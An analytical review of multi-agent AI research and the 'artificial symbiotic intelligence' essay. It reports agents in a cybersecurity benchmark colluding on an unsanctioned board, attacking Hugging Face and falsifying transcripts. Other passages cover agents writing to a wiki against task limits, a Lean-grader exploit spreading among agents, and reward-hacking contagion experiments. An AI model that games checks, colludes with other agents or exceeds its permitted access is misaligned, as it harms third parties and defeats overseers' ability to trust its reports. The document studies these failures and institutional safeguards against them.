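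Lewis offers a plainer explanation of the vocabulary. An OpenClaw agent regularly reads files about its own memory and limits, and its underlying model has learned from a great deal of philosophy, so it is not surprising that the agent describes a cleared memory in philosophers' terms. The description can be accurate without anyone experiencing anything. Lewis worked from a public collection of 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments from the site's first twelve days, and looked closely at three agents whose posts carried machine signatures that rule out a human writer. The agents put pieces of human culture to practical use. For example, Islamic scholars authenticate reports about Muhammad by their chains of transmission, and the agents adapted this method to decide whether to trust a skill or a memory. That practical use makes the borrowing more interesting than a parody religion, but we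 can't tell from three agents chosen for close reading how common it was.

### How much of it was social

*OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reproduces the forum's homepage, where the site's own counters showed over 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments. At least about 1.3 million agents had therefore never written a post. Attention was even more concentrated than posting. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) reports Wang and colleagues' finding that the top 10 per cent of posts received 96.64 per cent of all upvotes, which is far more unequal than human social systems usually are.

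The same paper cites two studies that found similarities between Moltbook and human forums, including a small number of very active members and very popular posts. This is weak evidence of social life, because any site that shows popular posts to more readers will tend to make them more popular, whether people or agents are voting. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) asks whether posting there was "meaningfully social" or "largely an as-if performance". To answer that, one would need to know whether agents changed what they did because of what others had written, which vote counts don't measure.

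It is also uncertain how much of the writing came from agents acting on their own. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as having no human users in the loop, but people set up the agents, chose their instructions and could tell them what to post. The operator of one highly upvoted bot said in a comment at the newsletter Import AI that the bot was a mid-2024 system with "no general-purpose agentic capabilities", and that Claude had written a script that made it post every so often. The operator attributed the bot's success to the site's poor engineering.

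*Form Without Function* (2026), a study from April, the month after Meta bought the site, cites a report by the security company Wiz that an exposed database had revealed millions of access keys. Anyone with an agent's key could presumably also impersonate it by posting under its name. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) warns that data from such a new and fast-growing platform may not be valid, and these problems are good examples of why.

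The agents on Moltbook had no common task and no measure of success beyond votes, so the site is weak evidence for or against collective capability. But it does show that connecting a very large number of agents isn't enough to make them a productive society.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark in which each agent has to break into a practice system and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The company launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. An oversight in the benchmark made some tasks impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, discovered that other agents were running at the same time, and found a way to exchange messages with them.

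METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the week from 7 to 13 July. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a real company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. In a statement that Ananthaswamy quotes, Hugging Face said it believed the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. Most of the agents OpenAI had launched never used the board.

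Within days, this group had developed specialists and a hierarchy on its own, a possibility that Kim, Gu and colleagues had left open. At first the messages were mostly questions and requests. Then one agent began splitting the search for a general way of cheating into projects and assigning other agents to them. During its active periods, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and the agents it chose often passed on part of the work. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to this one. The group also developed signals such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to manage who did what.

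METR judged that the agents reached milestones none could have reached alone. Ananthaswamy compares such groups with termites, which are a few millimetres long but build nests that can be six or seven metres high. The gap between individual and group ability was much smaller for these agents, because each could already write programs and make plans, while no termite can design a nest. "Alone" here means within one agent's own run, and nobody tested whether a single agent with the combined running time of all 700 could have got as far. The case for a collective ability is still stronger than it was on Moltbook, because the agents worked in parallel on different parts of one problem and used each other's results.

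Much of this work was unnecessary. Within hours the agents had found a way to produce answers the scorer would have accepted. They did not rely on it, because they believed a further check would catch them, but OpenAI had never put that check in place. Hundreds of agents then spent days trying to get around the nonexistent check, and new arrivals learned of it from those already on the board. Smaller teams fail in a similar way when they do not correct one member's mistake. Having more members gave this group more labour but did not make it better at testing its main assumption.

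Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks in order to get information for the others. METR notes that agents who believed they had already disqualified themselves sometimes did this. Those agents had little left to lose, and a cheat that worked for everyone might have rescued them too, so their behavior was not necessarily sacrifice. Cooperation among the rest also needs no special explanation, because they had the same goal, faced the same scorer and could all use the same solution.

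Imitation also contributed to the attack. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reproduces the reasoning of an agent that decided to continue because of "peers doing it". Another agent concluded that the activity was malicious and took no part. In the LessWrong comments on *Brief independent investigation*, a reader asked for its name so that people could honour the agent.

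The finer details are less certain than the main events. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts to read, so they left much of the reading to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". Their data lacks a small fraction of the messages. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated, on a small scale.

A similar incident had happened in mid-June, when agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki during a task that was supposed to let them read the internet but not write to it. They asked each other for answers and pooled results, according to Clark in *Import AI 472*. Because similar agents did much the same thing twice under similar conditions, the most likely common cause is their training, which rewards finding a way to pass. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries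 from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reported that after the July attack, OpenAI slowed its development of frontier models while it strengthened its safeguards.

### Cheaters and whistleblowers

The DeepMind Institute lists an essay called "Cheaters and whistleblowers in the agent swarm". The title matches a study that Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind released on 3 September 2026. They wanted to see how a large group of agents collaborates on mathematics and had not planned to study cheating, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*.

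The team gave 100 agents 71 mathematical statements to prove in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The problems ranged from easy exercises to open questions. All the agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same core instructions, which cast them as peers at a scientific conference, but each had a different mathematical persona, tbreak reports. They could post on a public board, send private messages and read a shared library, where the system filed every proof the grader accepted. Under their instructions, proofs had to be genuine, and any attempt to bypass the checks would earn no credit.

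The agents honestly solved 37 problems in just under an hour. Then one of them found a flaw in the grader, which checked that the wording of each statement was unchanged but did not stop an agent from giving the symbols a new meaning. A student could use the same trick to "prove" that all prime numbers are odd by first defining "odd" as "greater than one". The fake proofs went into the library, where other agents found them and worked out the method. Within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

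Paglieri and colleagues sorted the agents by what they did:

| Group | Agents | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9 | Used the cheat without hesitating |
| Converts | 5 | Held back at first, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24 | Refused to cheat and protested |
| Unaware solvers | 62 | Never noticed |

Of the 38 agents that knew about the flaw, 14 cheated, or 37 per cent. The headline figure of 14 per cent makes cheating look rarer because it counts all the agents, and most of them did not know about the flaw and so could not choose to exploit it.

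Some converts wrote in their notes that they had watched fake proofs pass without penalty, and one decided that the warning in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff". Others wrote that they gave up on honest work because each problem closed for good once any agent had submitted an accepted answer, so cheats kept taking problems that honest agents were still trying to solve. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) describes the same trap using a hundred fishing boats. After a radio warning of whales, ninety boats go home, while ten keep fishing and bring back a catch. Each captain's conscience may be unchanged the next day, but the captains have now seen that following it can mean going without a catch while others profit.

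One whistleblower audited the library and told three other agents that they had been swindled. Another confirmed the flaw on a test file, declined to use it, warned everyone on the public board and quit. Others demanded that the organisers cancel the cheats' credit and reopen the problems. Several whistleblowers and some of the agents that had cheated proposed repairs to the grader.

The Next Web correctly stresses that nobody had asked the agents to police each other, but the set-up encouraged them to do so. They had a rule against cheating, a conference whose standards they could defend and, as Clark notes, a tool for reporting "bugs or grievances". A model trained to be honest and helpful may well use a complaints tool when it finds something to complain about. One whistleblower guessed that the open problems were there to test the agents' behaviour. The protests are good evidence that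 agents can apply a norm to one another, but not that they invented one.

The agents all ran on the same model, so differences in training can't explain why they split. Personas, randomness and timing could each account for some of the difference. An agent working on a hard proof, for example, might not have looked at the library until the problems were gone. Paglieri and colleagues saw the same division in other independent runs, so it was not a fluke, but they did not vary one condition at a time to find its cause.

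### What makes cheating spread

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) varied the conditions in 17 experiments on six leading models, with 20,111 agents in all. Reward hacking here means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. For the main comparisons, Vaid changed what an agent saw of its teammates' work.

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
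|---|---|
| An empty record, with the information that work passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected | 34% |
| On a new problem, after an accepted cheat on an earlier one | 70% |
| On a new problem, after an empty record on the earlier one | 32% |
| In a network of 256 agents, a neighbour that cheated | 44% |
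| In the same networks, no neighbour that cheated | 2% |

An accepted cheat shows an agent what the grader will let through, which could explain the 94 per cent without peer pressure. But when Vaid changed only the label, so that the record showed the same cheat as rejected, most agents still copied it, even though they had reason to think it would fail. Language models are very good at continuing whatever pattern is in front of them, and this seems to be enough to spread a bad habit even among agents with nothing to gain from it.

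Rejection by an AI reviewer was associated with a much lower rate of cheating, about the same as among agents that had nothing to copy. The two figures come from different set-ups, so they don't show that a reviewer cancels the effect of exposure. Rates without exposure ranged from 2 to 33 per cent, which suggests that the wording of a task matters a great deal. This may be why only 37 per cent of the informed agents cheated in the Google DeepMind study, where the instructions forbade it.

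The whistleblowers in that study could not remove a fake proof from the library, dispute another agent's claim or penalise a cheat, and nobody read their complaints until the run was over. Paglieri and colleagues called this "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity". Vaid's results suggest that marking the fake proofs as rejected would not have been enough, because agents would have kept reading and copying them. But hiding the proofs would have made the fraud harder to discover, because the whistleblowers found it by reading the same library from which the others learned to cheat.

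## September 2026: The essay's argument, step by step

*Artificial symbiotic intelligence* came out three weeks after the Google DeepMind study in which some agents cheated and others protested. By then it was clear that agents could form large groups and that the groups could go wrong. Bratton and colleagues go further and argue that general intelligence may arrive in the form of such groups, and that the history of life is a reason to expect this.

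### Two arguments in one

Set out in order, the steps are these:

1. The major transitions in life on Earth, from many-celled bodies to human culture, were highly social.
2. The next intelligence explosion "will be no different".
3. An AI agent "appears singular, but is a multitude": models, memories and tools come together in it for a time, and the combination changes with the context.
4. The collective intelligence of a network of agents lies in the rules, procedures, precedents and feedback of the scaffold, more than in any one agent.
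5. A well-orchestrated scaffold can often outperform a single model that is nominally smarter.
6. Performance in a role does not depend directly on whether a person, an AI or a mixed group fills it.
7. So AGI may arrive through societies of agents whose collective capacities exceed those of any one model, and people must learn to orchestrate, govern and live within networks of agents and people.

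The claims about history and AGI come from the essay's own summary, while those about agents, scaffolds and roles come from passages that Neely quotes or paraphrases.

The essay makes two arguments. The first draws on the history of life to predict the next intelligence explosion, and the second draws on how engineers now build agents to predict the likely form of AGI. Either could fail without the other. Someone who thinks mitochondria have nothing to do with software could still expect a well-run team of agents to reach AGI first. A reader who accepts the whole history could expect the next explosion to be a human society using one extremely capable model, much as the printing press greatly increased what Europeans collectively knew without being a society itself.

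### What changed after March

Much of the argument had already appeared in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, which Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas published in Science in March 2026. Manyika replaced Evans as a co-author for the essay. Both pieces start from the major transitions, reject the idea of a lone mind, and predict that people and agents will work in mixed groups.

The main difference from March is that Evans and colleagues are less confident about one of their two predictions. In March, they called the vision of a single self-improving mind "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption". In September, they say only that AGI "may" take another form. They still use "will" in their forecast about the next intelligence explosion.

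The meaning of "multitude" has also changed. The March article's main example was the society of thought inside a single reasoning model. In the passage that Neely quotes, the multitude consists of models, memories and tools. This version is easier to verify, because anyone with access to a scaffold can list its parts, whereas there is no way to check how many speakers a transcript contains.

A third change concerns roles. Evans and colleagues used them to explain how institutions keep order. In their example, a courtroom works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. In Neely's paraphrase, the essay instead connects roles to how well the work gets done, which is a more doubtful claim.

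Evans and colleagues also wrote that "in a very real sense" the intelligence explosion is already here, by which they mean that a new collective form of thinking has appeared. They pointed to the debates inside reasoning models, to people working with AI in every knowledge profession, and to agents that are beginning to copy themselves. All of these exist, but their definition is much easier to meet than Good's, in which each gain helps to produce the next. A lawyer who drafts contracts with a chatbot, for example, is not part of any such loop. Readers who assume Good's definition will find the claim more alarming than the evidence warrants.

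### From primate groups to language models

Evans and colleagues support the historical argument with a sequence of earlier intelligence explosions. They write that each was the emergence of a new social unit of thinking and "not an upgrade to individual cognitive hardware".

Evans and colleagues begin with primates, whose intelligence, they argue, grew with the size of the social group and not with the difficulty of the habitat. Language then made possible what the psychologist Michael Tomasello calls the cultural ratchet, by which knowledge builds up over generations without anyone having to rediscover all of it. A ten-year-old can learn long division in a few weeks, although mathematicians took centuries to develop it. Writing, law and bureaucracy then turned social intelligence into institutions that can plan over longer periods than any of their members. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain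 accounts did not understand how they served the wider economy, and Evans and colleagues conclude that "the system was functionally more intelligent than he was". AI is the latest step. Language models learn from the record left by the earlier steps, so the essay describes them as the ratchet "made computationally active".

The first item fits the description badly. If living in large groups made primates cleverer, it did so by favouring individuals with larger brains. Social life would then have caused an upgrade to individual hardware, and a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. The same history could therefore support a different forecast, in which competition and cooperation among many AI systems lead developers to build much better single models. Biologists also still disagree about whether group size or diet better explains the differences among primates.

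The scribe is a better example, though a narrow one. The grain accounts held more than the scribe could remember, but they couldn't do other cognitive tasks, such as holding a conversation. Organisations often outperform their members at a single task, and even a filing cabinet holds more than its owner can remember. AGI has to match people across most cognitive tasks, so the relevant comparison is with a whole city, which has doctors, builders and teachers. A city is more capable than any of its residents because they are already general and have learned different things. Agents that run on one model are also general to some degree, but they have all learned the same things.

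The last step in the sequence infers what form powerful AI will take from where a model's abilities came from. Farrell (2026), in *Agentic AI is myth set in motion*, starts from nearly the same place but reaches a different conclusion. Farrell and Shalizi see AI as "a kind of condensate of human culture" and compare it to a vast version of the Homeric songs that can narrate itself and act out the story. They do not regard it as an individual intelligence in the making, and their account does not require it to be a society either. They build on a 2025 article that Evans himself helped to write. The fact that language models learned from millions of people matters for deciding whom to credit and perhaps whom to pay, but it leaves open whether the best AI will consist of one system or thousands.

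### Agents that copy themselves

The most concrete part of the March article describes how a society of agents might grow out of a single agent. An agent with a hard problem starts copies of itself, gives each part of the work and combines the results. A copy that meets a subproblem too hard for it can start its own group, and each group dissolves once its problem is solved. Evans and colleagues see disagreement among the copies as a resource the agents can use wherever it helps.

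Suppose an agent has to check the 64 chapters of a building code against a new safety law. It starts four copies and gives each of them 16 chapters. Each copy starts four more and gives each of them four chapters. Those copies each start another four, which check one chapter each, bringing the total to 84 copies. If a chapter takes an hour, a single agent needs 64 hours. If dividing the work and combining the results each take 15 minutes at each of the three levels, the group finishes in two and a half hours, about 26 times as fast.

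But before anyone can check a chapter, somebody may need to decide what the law means by "occupied building", which may require reading several cases in order. If that takes a tenth of the original 64 hours, the group needs 6.4 hours for it, 0.9 for the chapters and 1.5 for coordination, or 8.8 hours in total. That is only about seven times as fast as the single agent, and adding more copies could never bring the total below 6.4 hours. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

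A larger group is also more likely to produce at least one error. If each of the 84 copies returns a sound report 98 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, all 84 reports will be sound only about 18 per cent of the time. If a checking step catches and repairs nine faults out of ten, the figure rises to about 85 per cent. So the same copies can be nearly useless or fairly dependable, depending on the procedure around them. This is the best argument for the essay's emphasis on the scaffold, and explains why Evans and colleagues want disagreement built in.

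The 84 copies are less obviously a society. They begin with the same model and memory, differ only in what they read afterwards, and disappear when they have reported. One could equally describe them as a single agent that has found a way to read 64 chapters at once. The choice of description matters for an argument that contrasts a society with a single mind, because Good's definition also allows his machine to copy itself.

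### What "symbiotic" adds

The copies checking the building code are a multi-agent system, but they are not symbiotic. In biology, symbiosis is a close and lasting association between different species. The term covers parasites such as tapeworms as well as mutually beneficial partnerships such as lichens, although in everyday use it refers only to the beneficial kind. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider brought the term into computing with his 1960 paper *Man-Computer Symbiosis*. His model was the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it. The tree can't reproduce without the wasp, and the wasp's larvae feed inside the fig.

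Applied to AI, symbiosis means that people are part of the system, not just its customers, and that both the people and the machines change. In the online shop described earlier, a programmer approves the finished work. If that is all the programmer does, the system includes a person but hardly changes anyone. Suppose instead that the scaffold stores the reason for each rejection, and the planning agent reads those reasons before the next job. Meanwhile, the programmer writes less code and gets better at describing exactly what is wanted. After a year, both would do worse with a new partner. The model inside the agents may be the same as at the start, because the machine's side of the learning is in the stored memory and rules. This is why the idea of symbiosis fits the claim that collective intelligence lies in the scaffold.

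Paschkewitz and Patt (2020), who had developed laboratory automation and planning tools, set a stricter test for symbiosis in *Can AI Make Your Job More Interesting?* They held that adding automation to a workplace is not symbiosis, because the machines gain little or nothing from the people. An AI teammate came closer, in their view. By this standard, it is hard to say what a language model gains from its users. When people correct a model's mistakes, the clear beneficiary is the developer, which may be able to train the next model on the corrections. The partnership may then be between the users and a company, with the model as what they exchange.

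The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?* describes a working group that considered symbiogenesis as an alternative to the familiar stories in which AI either dominates people or serves them as a tool. Evans and Agüera y Arcas both have posts at the institute. Symbiogenesis is a stronger idea than symbiosis because the partners have to merge, and present-day AI does not meet the biological conditions for that. A merger could still involve domination, since the mitochondrion is a full partner in the cell but cannot leave it.

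### Centaurs

Evans and colleagues call a working unit of people and AI a centaur. It may be one person directing many agents, one AI serving many people, or a changing mixture. The same person may join and leave several centaurs in a day. Their precedent for this kind of composite actor is the corporation, which has its own legal identity and acts in ways that no single member fully controls.

Neely (2026), in *Centaur or reverse centaur (Asterisk)*, uses a distinction between centaurs and reverse centaurs that the historian Ada Palmer borrowed from the writer Cory Doctorow. In a centaur, the machine extends what the person can do. Palmer's example comes from Bowling Green, Kentucky, where a model helped a few people sort 8,000 survey responses from residents, which they could never have read in full. In a reverse centaur, the person serves the machine by checking its output, correcting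 its errors and running its errands. Neely thinks companies often promise their staff the first arrangement but build the second. A reverse centaur leaves people with the chores and takes away the practice they would get in a centaur, where the tool amplifies a skill they still use.

Both arrangements are symbiotic in the essay's sense, because people are parts of the system and both sides change. A system can therefore be symbiotic whether or not the people in it end up better off. Since the essay recommends learning to "live within" such networks, it also needs to explain which ones are worth living in.

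A deeper problem comes from the claim that performance does not depend directly on who or what fills a role. If that is true, an operator can replace the people in a mixed society with agents, one role at a time, until no people remain, without losing any performance. The more confident one is in the claim, the less reason there is to expect the society to stay symbiotic.

Something similar has already happened in chess, where the term "centaur" became popular. In 1998 Garry Kasparov promoted games between teams that each paired a player with a computer. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament that was open to grandmasters with their own machines. For a few years it seemed that a person and a machine with a good way of working together would beat either alone. Chess programs have since become so strong that it is doubtful whether a person's help adds anything.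 Most work is much less closed than chess, and people may remain useful for longer where somebody has to decide what counts as success. There may also be reasons other than performance to keep people in a role. Neely accepts the essay's point about roles for the quality of the output but rejects it for accountability, since a named person still has to answer for the system.

### Whether the past predicts the next explosion

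Going from social transitions in the past to a social explosion in the future is an induction, so its strength depends on how the past cases came to be on the list. Laplace's rule of succession gives an idea of the best case. If a process has had the same result n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance of that result next time is

(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry listed eight transitions in 1995. If all eight were social, the rule gives a 90 per cent chance that the next one will be social.

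The rule works only if nobody picked the cases with the result in mind. But Maynard Smith and Szathmáry were looking largely for mergers, and a merger of separate units is social almost by definition. Their list may therefore support the prediction that the next major transition will be social, but it can't show that AI will be a major transition.

A fairer sample would include every large gain in intelligence, whether or not anything merged. Octopuses would fit the essay's premise poorly, because they solve puzzles, have large brains for invertebrates, and live mostly alone. The growth of the human brain would also fit poorly, to the extent that individuals became cleverer one by one. Social life has clearly mattered a great deal to human intelligence, and the ratchet is a convincing account of why people know so much more than ancestors who had the same brains. But the premise then becomes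 that large gains in intelligence are usually social, especially among humans, which is weaker than the essay's summary suggests.

Even a pattern without exceptions in evolution might not hold in engineering. Every animal that flies under its own power beats its wings. Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats all evolved this separately, but aeroplanes have fixed wings because engineers could use propellers and natural selection could not. Selection can also work only with units that already survive and reproduce. Joining existing organisms was therefore one of the few ways it could produce something much larger, whereas a laboratory with enough money can train a larger model.

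Some engineering constraints favour using many agents. A model can process only a limited amount of text at a time. Hospitals and banks will not pool their records for a single system. A programmer may trust a test more if one agent wrote the program and another wrote the test. These are good reasons to expect AI systems with many parts, and they don't depend on biology. The history of mitochondria may have suggested where to look for them, but the case for a society of agents has to rest on reasons like these.

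### From parts to a society

The engineering argument starts from the observation that an agent is a multitude. This is plainly true in one sense, since an agent has a memory and tools besides its model, and many of the best agents use several models. But a laptop also has a processor, a memory and a disk, and it isn't a society. Members of a society can hold different information, act separately and disagree with each other, which a memory file can't do. The meaning of "multitude" has to change for the argument to get from "an agent has many parts" to "AGI may be a society of agents".

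*AGIs as collectives* (Ngo, 2020) contrasts an AGI made up of many agents with a single AGI that has many modules. Ngo thought the first might be easier to interpret and more flexible, but harder to fine-tune. This comparison would make little sense if every modular system were already a collective. Minsky made a similar qualification in a passage that Ananthaswamy quotes, writing that joining simple agents leads to intelligence only "in certain very special ways".

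The claim that a scaffold can beat a smarter model survives this objection, because it is about results. Suppose two models attempt the same set of tasks, each with two scaffolds, and succeed at these rates:

| | Simple scaffold | Good scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 20% | 50% |
| Stronger model | 45% | 80% |

In this example, the weaker model with the good scaffold beats the stronger model with the simple one, by 50 per cent to 45. The essay claims that this happens, and there are surely real cases. But the stronger model with the good scaffold does best of all. Changing the scaffold adds 30 or 35 points and changing the model adds 25 or 30, so it would be misleading to attribute the capability to either alone. Similarly, a different scaffold raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by more than 37 points, which shows how much a scaffold can add to that particular model. A model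 from 2022 with the same scaffold would presumably have scored close to zero.

A scaffold's advantage can also be temporary. In 2022, users found that language models answered better if told to work step by step. Developers later trained reasoning models to do this without being told, so the procedure became part of the model. If a new model scored 85 per cent with the simple scaffold in the example, the good scaffold would no longer be needed for those tasks. Engineers would then probably build a more ambitious scaffold for harder tasks, and models and scaffolds could keep improving together for a long time. The comparison with a "nominally smarter" model doesn't show which will be ahead when AGI arrives.

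The claim about roles also needs a qualification. A trial goes differently if the judge has not read the case, even though the role is the same. Kim, Gu and colleagues found that adding a weaker model to a centralised team usually lowered the team's score. The essay's word "directly", if Neely's paraphrase preserves it, leaves room for this. Whether a person or a program fills a role matters only if it affects how well the job is done. This is sensible, but it brings the quality of individual models back into an argument that was meant to look beyond them.

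The argument also has a gap before its conclusion, because AGI requires breadth. A team of agents that outperforms any single model at financial analysis but does worse at planning would be useful to financial analysts without being AGI. To support the conclusion, orchestration would have to help across most cognitive tasks, but experiments so far have found that whether it helps depends heavily on the task.

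### What could count against it

The social view of AGI doesn't help predict which kind of AGI to expect, because every possible AGI would be social in at least one sense and so none could contradict it. Suppose that next year a single model, with no team and hardly any scaffold, matches people at nearly everything. A defender of the view could reply that the model's reasoning contains a society of thought. If the model reasons in internal numbers, with no voices, the defender could point to the millions of people whose writing it learned from. And if someone trained a model without human writing, its sub-networks would still cooperate, much as the columns of the brain do in the Noema essay by Agüera y Arcas and Manyika.

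The social view is a way of looking at AI, so it can be judged by the research it suggests, even if it isn't falsifiable. Evans and colleagues have a good case by that standard. They point out that social scientists have studied for a century how size, hierarchy, roles and conflict affect group performance, and that almost nobody has applied this work to AI reasoning. Today's models produce a single conversation, "an AI town hall transcript", whereas an effective organisation would have specialists and several parallel discussions. Researchers can try adding a devil's advocate or a second committee in an afternoon, and they will learn something whether or not models are really societies.

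The prediction about AGI could be tested if researchers defined in advance what counts as a separate member of a society. For example, members might need to hold different information or memories and be able to act without each other. A test would then give one agent the same tools, information and total computing budget as the society. The thesis would gain support if the society did better across most tasks and kept its lead as models improved. A lead that shrank with each new model would count against the thesis, even if the single agent's reasoning contained many voices. The equal-budget experiments of 2025 and 2026 are early versions of this test, with small teams and mixed results.

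Another test would measure how much progress comes from better models and how much from better orchestration. Suppose the best system goes from 40 to 80 per cent on a broad set of tasks in a year. Researchers could run the old model with the new scaffold, and the new model with the old scaffold. If the old model reaches 70 per cent with the new scaffold and the new model reaches 48 with the old one, most of the gain came from orchestration. If the figures are reversed, most of it came from better models. Repeating this test over several years would give better evidence about the likely form of AGI than comparisons with evolution.

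### "May" and "will"

"AGI may arrive as a society" is compatible with AGI arriving as a single model, so that outcome would not count against the claim as it would against a forecast that gave societies a 90 per cent chance. The word "may" fits the evidence, but it makes the claim much less interesting than the March article's "almost certainly wrong", since few people who expect a single powerful system would deny that a society is possible.

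Others had made the claim more precisely. *The gathering swarm* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, described interacting agents as potentially "a more plausible route" to AGI than a single entity. Such a comparison implies that this route is more likely than the alternative. Bratton and colleagues use the much stronger "will", but only about the next intelligence explosion. They could consistently hold that the explosion will involve a whole society even if the AGI in the middle of it is one model. But then the biological history, which supports only the claim about the explosion, would not support the claim about AGI.

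Later essays from the DeepMind Institute are more tentative about the role of a society of agents. In *What comes after AGI?*, Genewein (2026) lists better coordination among agents as one of four pathways from AGI to superintelligence, beside larger models and more data, new technical paradigms, and AI that improves itself. All four start from AGI, so they don't settle how AGI will arrive. In *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) give coordination a more central role in a different question, arguing that economic transformation depends on agents crossing thresholds of coordination as well as on their skills. That could be true even if a single model reaches AGI first, because a very capable system that cannot work with suppliers, customers and other agents may have little effect on a business.

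The essay's practical conclusion, that people must learn to orchestrate and govern networks of agents, needs much less support than its forecast. It doesn't depend on the major transitions, and it would hold even if a society of agents had a one in ten chance of becoming AGI. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face in July, and the company would have had the same problem whether or not they were counted as a step towards AGI.

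## 2025 to 2026: Proposals for governing societies of agents

If the intelligence of a network of agents lies in its scaffold, as Bratton and colleagues argue, then orchestrating the network and governing it are nearly the same activity, because whoever writes the scaffold's rules decides both what the network is able to do and what it is allowed to do. In the online shop, requiring a programmer to approve every release protects customers from faulty software but limits how many releases the shop can make in a day. An operator who wants more output therefore has a reason to weaken that requirement.

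The March 2026 Science article, which Evans wrote with two of the essay's authors, had outlined a way to govern such networks. It proposed *institutional alignment*, which means keeping agents' behaviour acceptable through roles, rules and mutual checks as well as by training each model.

### From correcting a model to running a court

Developers shape a model's behaviour largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People pick the better of two answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child. They call the method "fundamentally dyadic", meaning it involves two parties, and argue that it cannot scale to billions of agents.

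The number of agents isn't quite the problem, because a developer can train a model once and run a billion agents on it, all with the same corrections. But this training mostly leaves out how agents affect each other. A rater judges one answer to one user, and a model that behaves well there may behave differently after reading that other agents have cheated and got away with it. A group can even have a bias that none of its members has. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes an experiment in which language-model agents earned a reward for choosing the same name as their partner. The agents settled on shared names, and a population could develop a strong preference for one name even when no agent showed that preference on its own, so testing each agent separately would not have revealed it.

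Evans and colleagues want agents to have institutions like those people rely on, such as courts, markets and bureaucracies. A trial can reach a fair verdict even if both attorneys care only about winning, because each has a reason to expose the weak points in the other's case. Similarly, one agent might propose a payment, another might look for reasons to refuse it, and a third might be able to release the money but not propose payments. Each role's duties would stay the same whichever model filled it.

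The idea of institutional alignment draws on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990). Ostrom studied communities that had shared pastures, water or fish for generations without ruining them. These communities tended to have monitors who answered to the users, penalties that grew with repeated offences, and a cheap way to settle disputes, and they let users help change the rules. The whistleblowers in Google DeepMind's mathematics experiment acted as monitors, but the group had no penalties and nobody to settle disputes. Penalties are also harder to apply to agents than to fishermen. A fisherman banned from the fishing ground loses his living, but an operator can replace a banned agent with another copy in seconds, so a penalty has to affect the operator to be much of a deterrent.

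### A labour department audits a hiring system

Evans and colleagues think institutions of this kind are most urgent in government, where AI systems may help decide who gets a job, a benefit or a prison sentence. Their answer to the question of who would audit the auditors is "constitutional in structure". Governments would run AI systems with explicit values, such as transparency, equity and due process. These systems would check those of private companies and other branches of government, which would check them in return.

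In their example, a labour department's AI audits a company's hiring algorithm for disparate impact, which occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a much greater disadvantage than another. They do not describe the audit itself, but American employment law suggests how it might go. Suppose a haulage company wants dispatchers, and its system shortlists 200 of 1,000 men and 60 of 500 women. The rates are 20 and 12 per cent, so women do 60 per cent as well as men. Under a rule of thumb that American agencies adopted in 1978, anything below 80 per cent is a warning sign. With this many applicants, the gap is very unlikely to be chance. (If the system had shortlisted 10 of 50 men and 6 of 50 women, it easily could be.)

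The department's system sends the company a request for an explanation. The company answers that its hiring system favours people who have driven a lorry, and that more of the men have. Dispatchers work at a desk, so the department's system checks the company's records to see whether driving experience matters. It finds that dispatchers who never drove a lorry do the job just as well. When it runs the hiring system again without the preference, the ratio rises to 90 per cent. The company could have used a fairer method without hiring worse dispatchers.

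The company sets its own system's aims, probably to fill jobs quickly with people who will stay. The department's system gets its values from the law and from the officials who interpret it, and their priorities can change suddenly. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Human inspectors who receive such an order can argue, delay or resign, whereas an AI auditor would probably apply the new settings. Whether that is good depends on one's view of the order, but it makes the auditor a weaker check on the government that runs it.

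The audit also depends on what evidence the company has to hand over. If it sends only totals, the department has to trust them. The department's system could calculate the totals itself from a record of every application and decision, though the company may not know every applicant's sex or ethnicity. The most useful evidence would come from running the hiring system on invented applicants, such as pairs of CVs that differ only in the name. A hiring system that detected the test might behave better during it, as the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars did during emissions tests. The department could make the test harder to detect by mixing the invented CVs with real ones.

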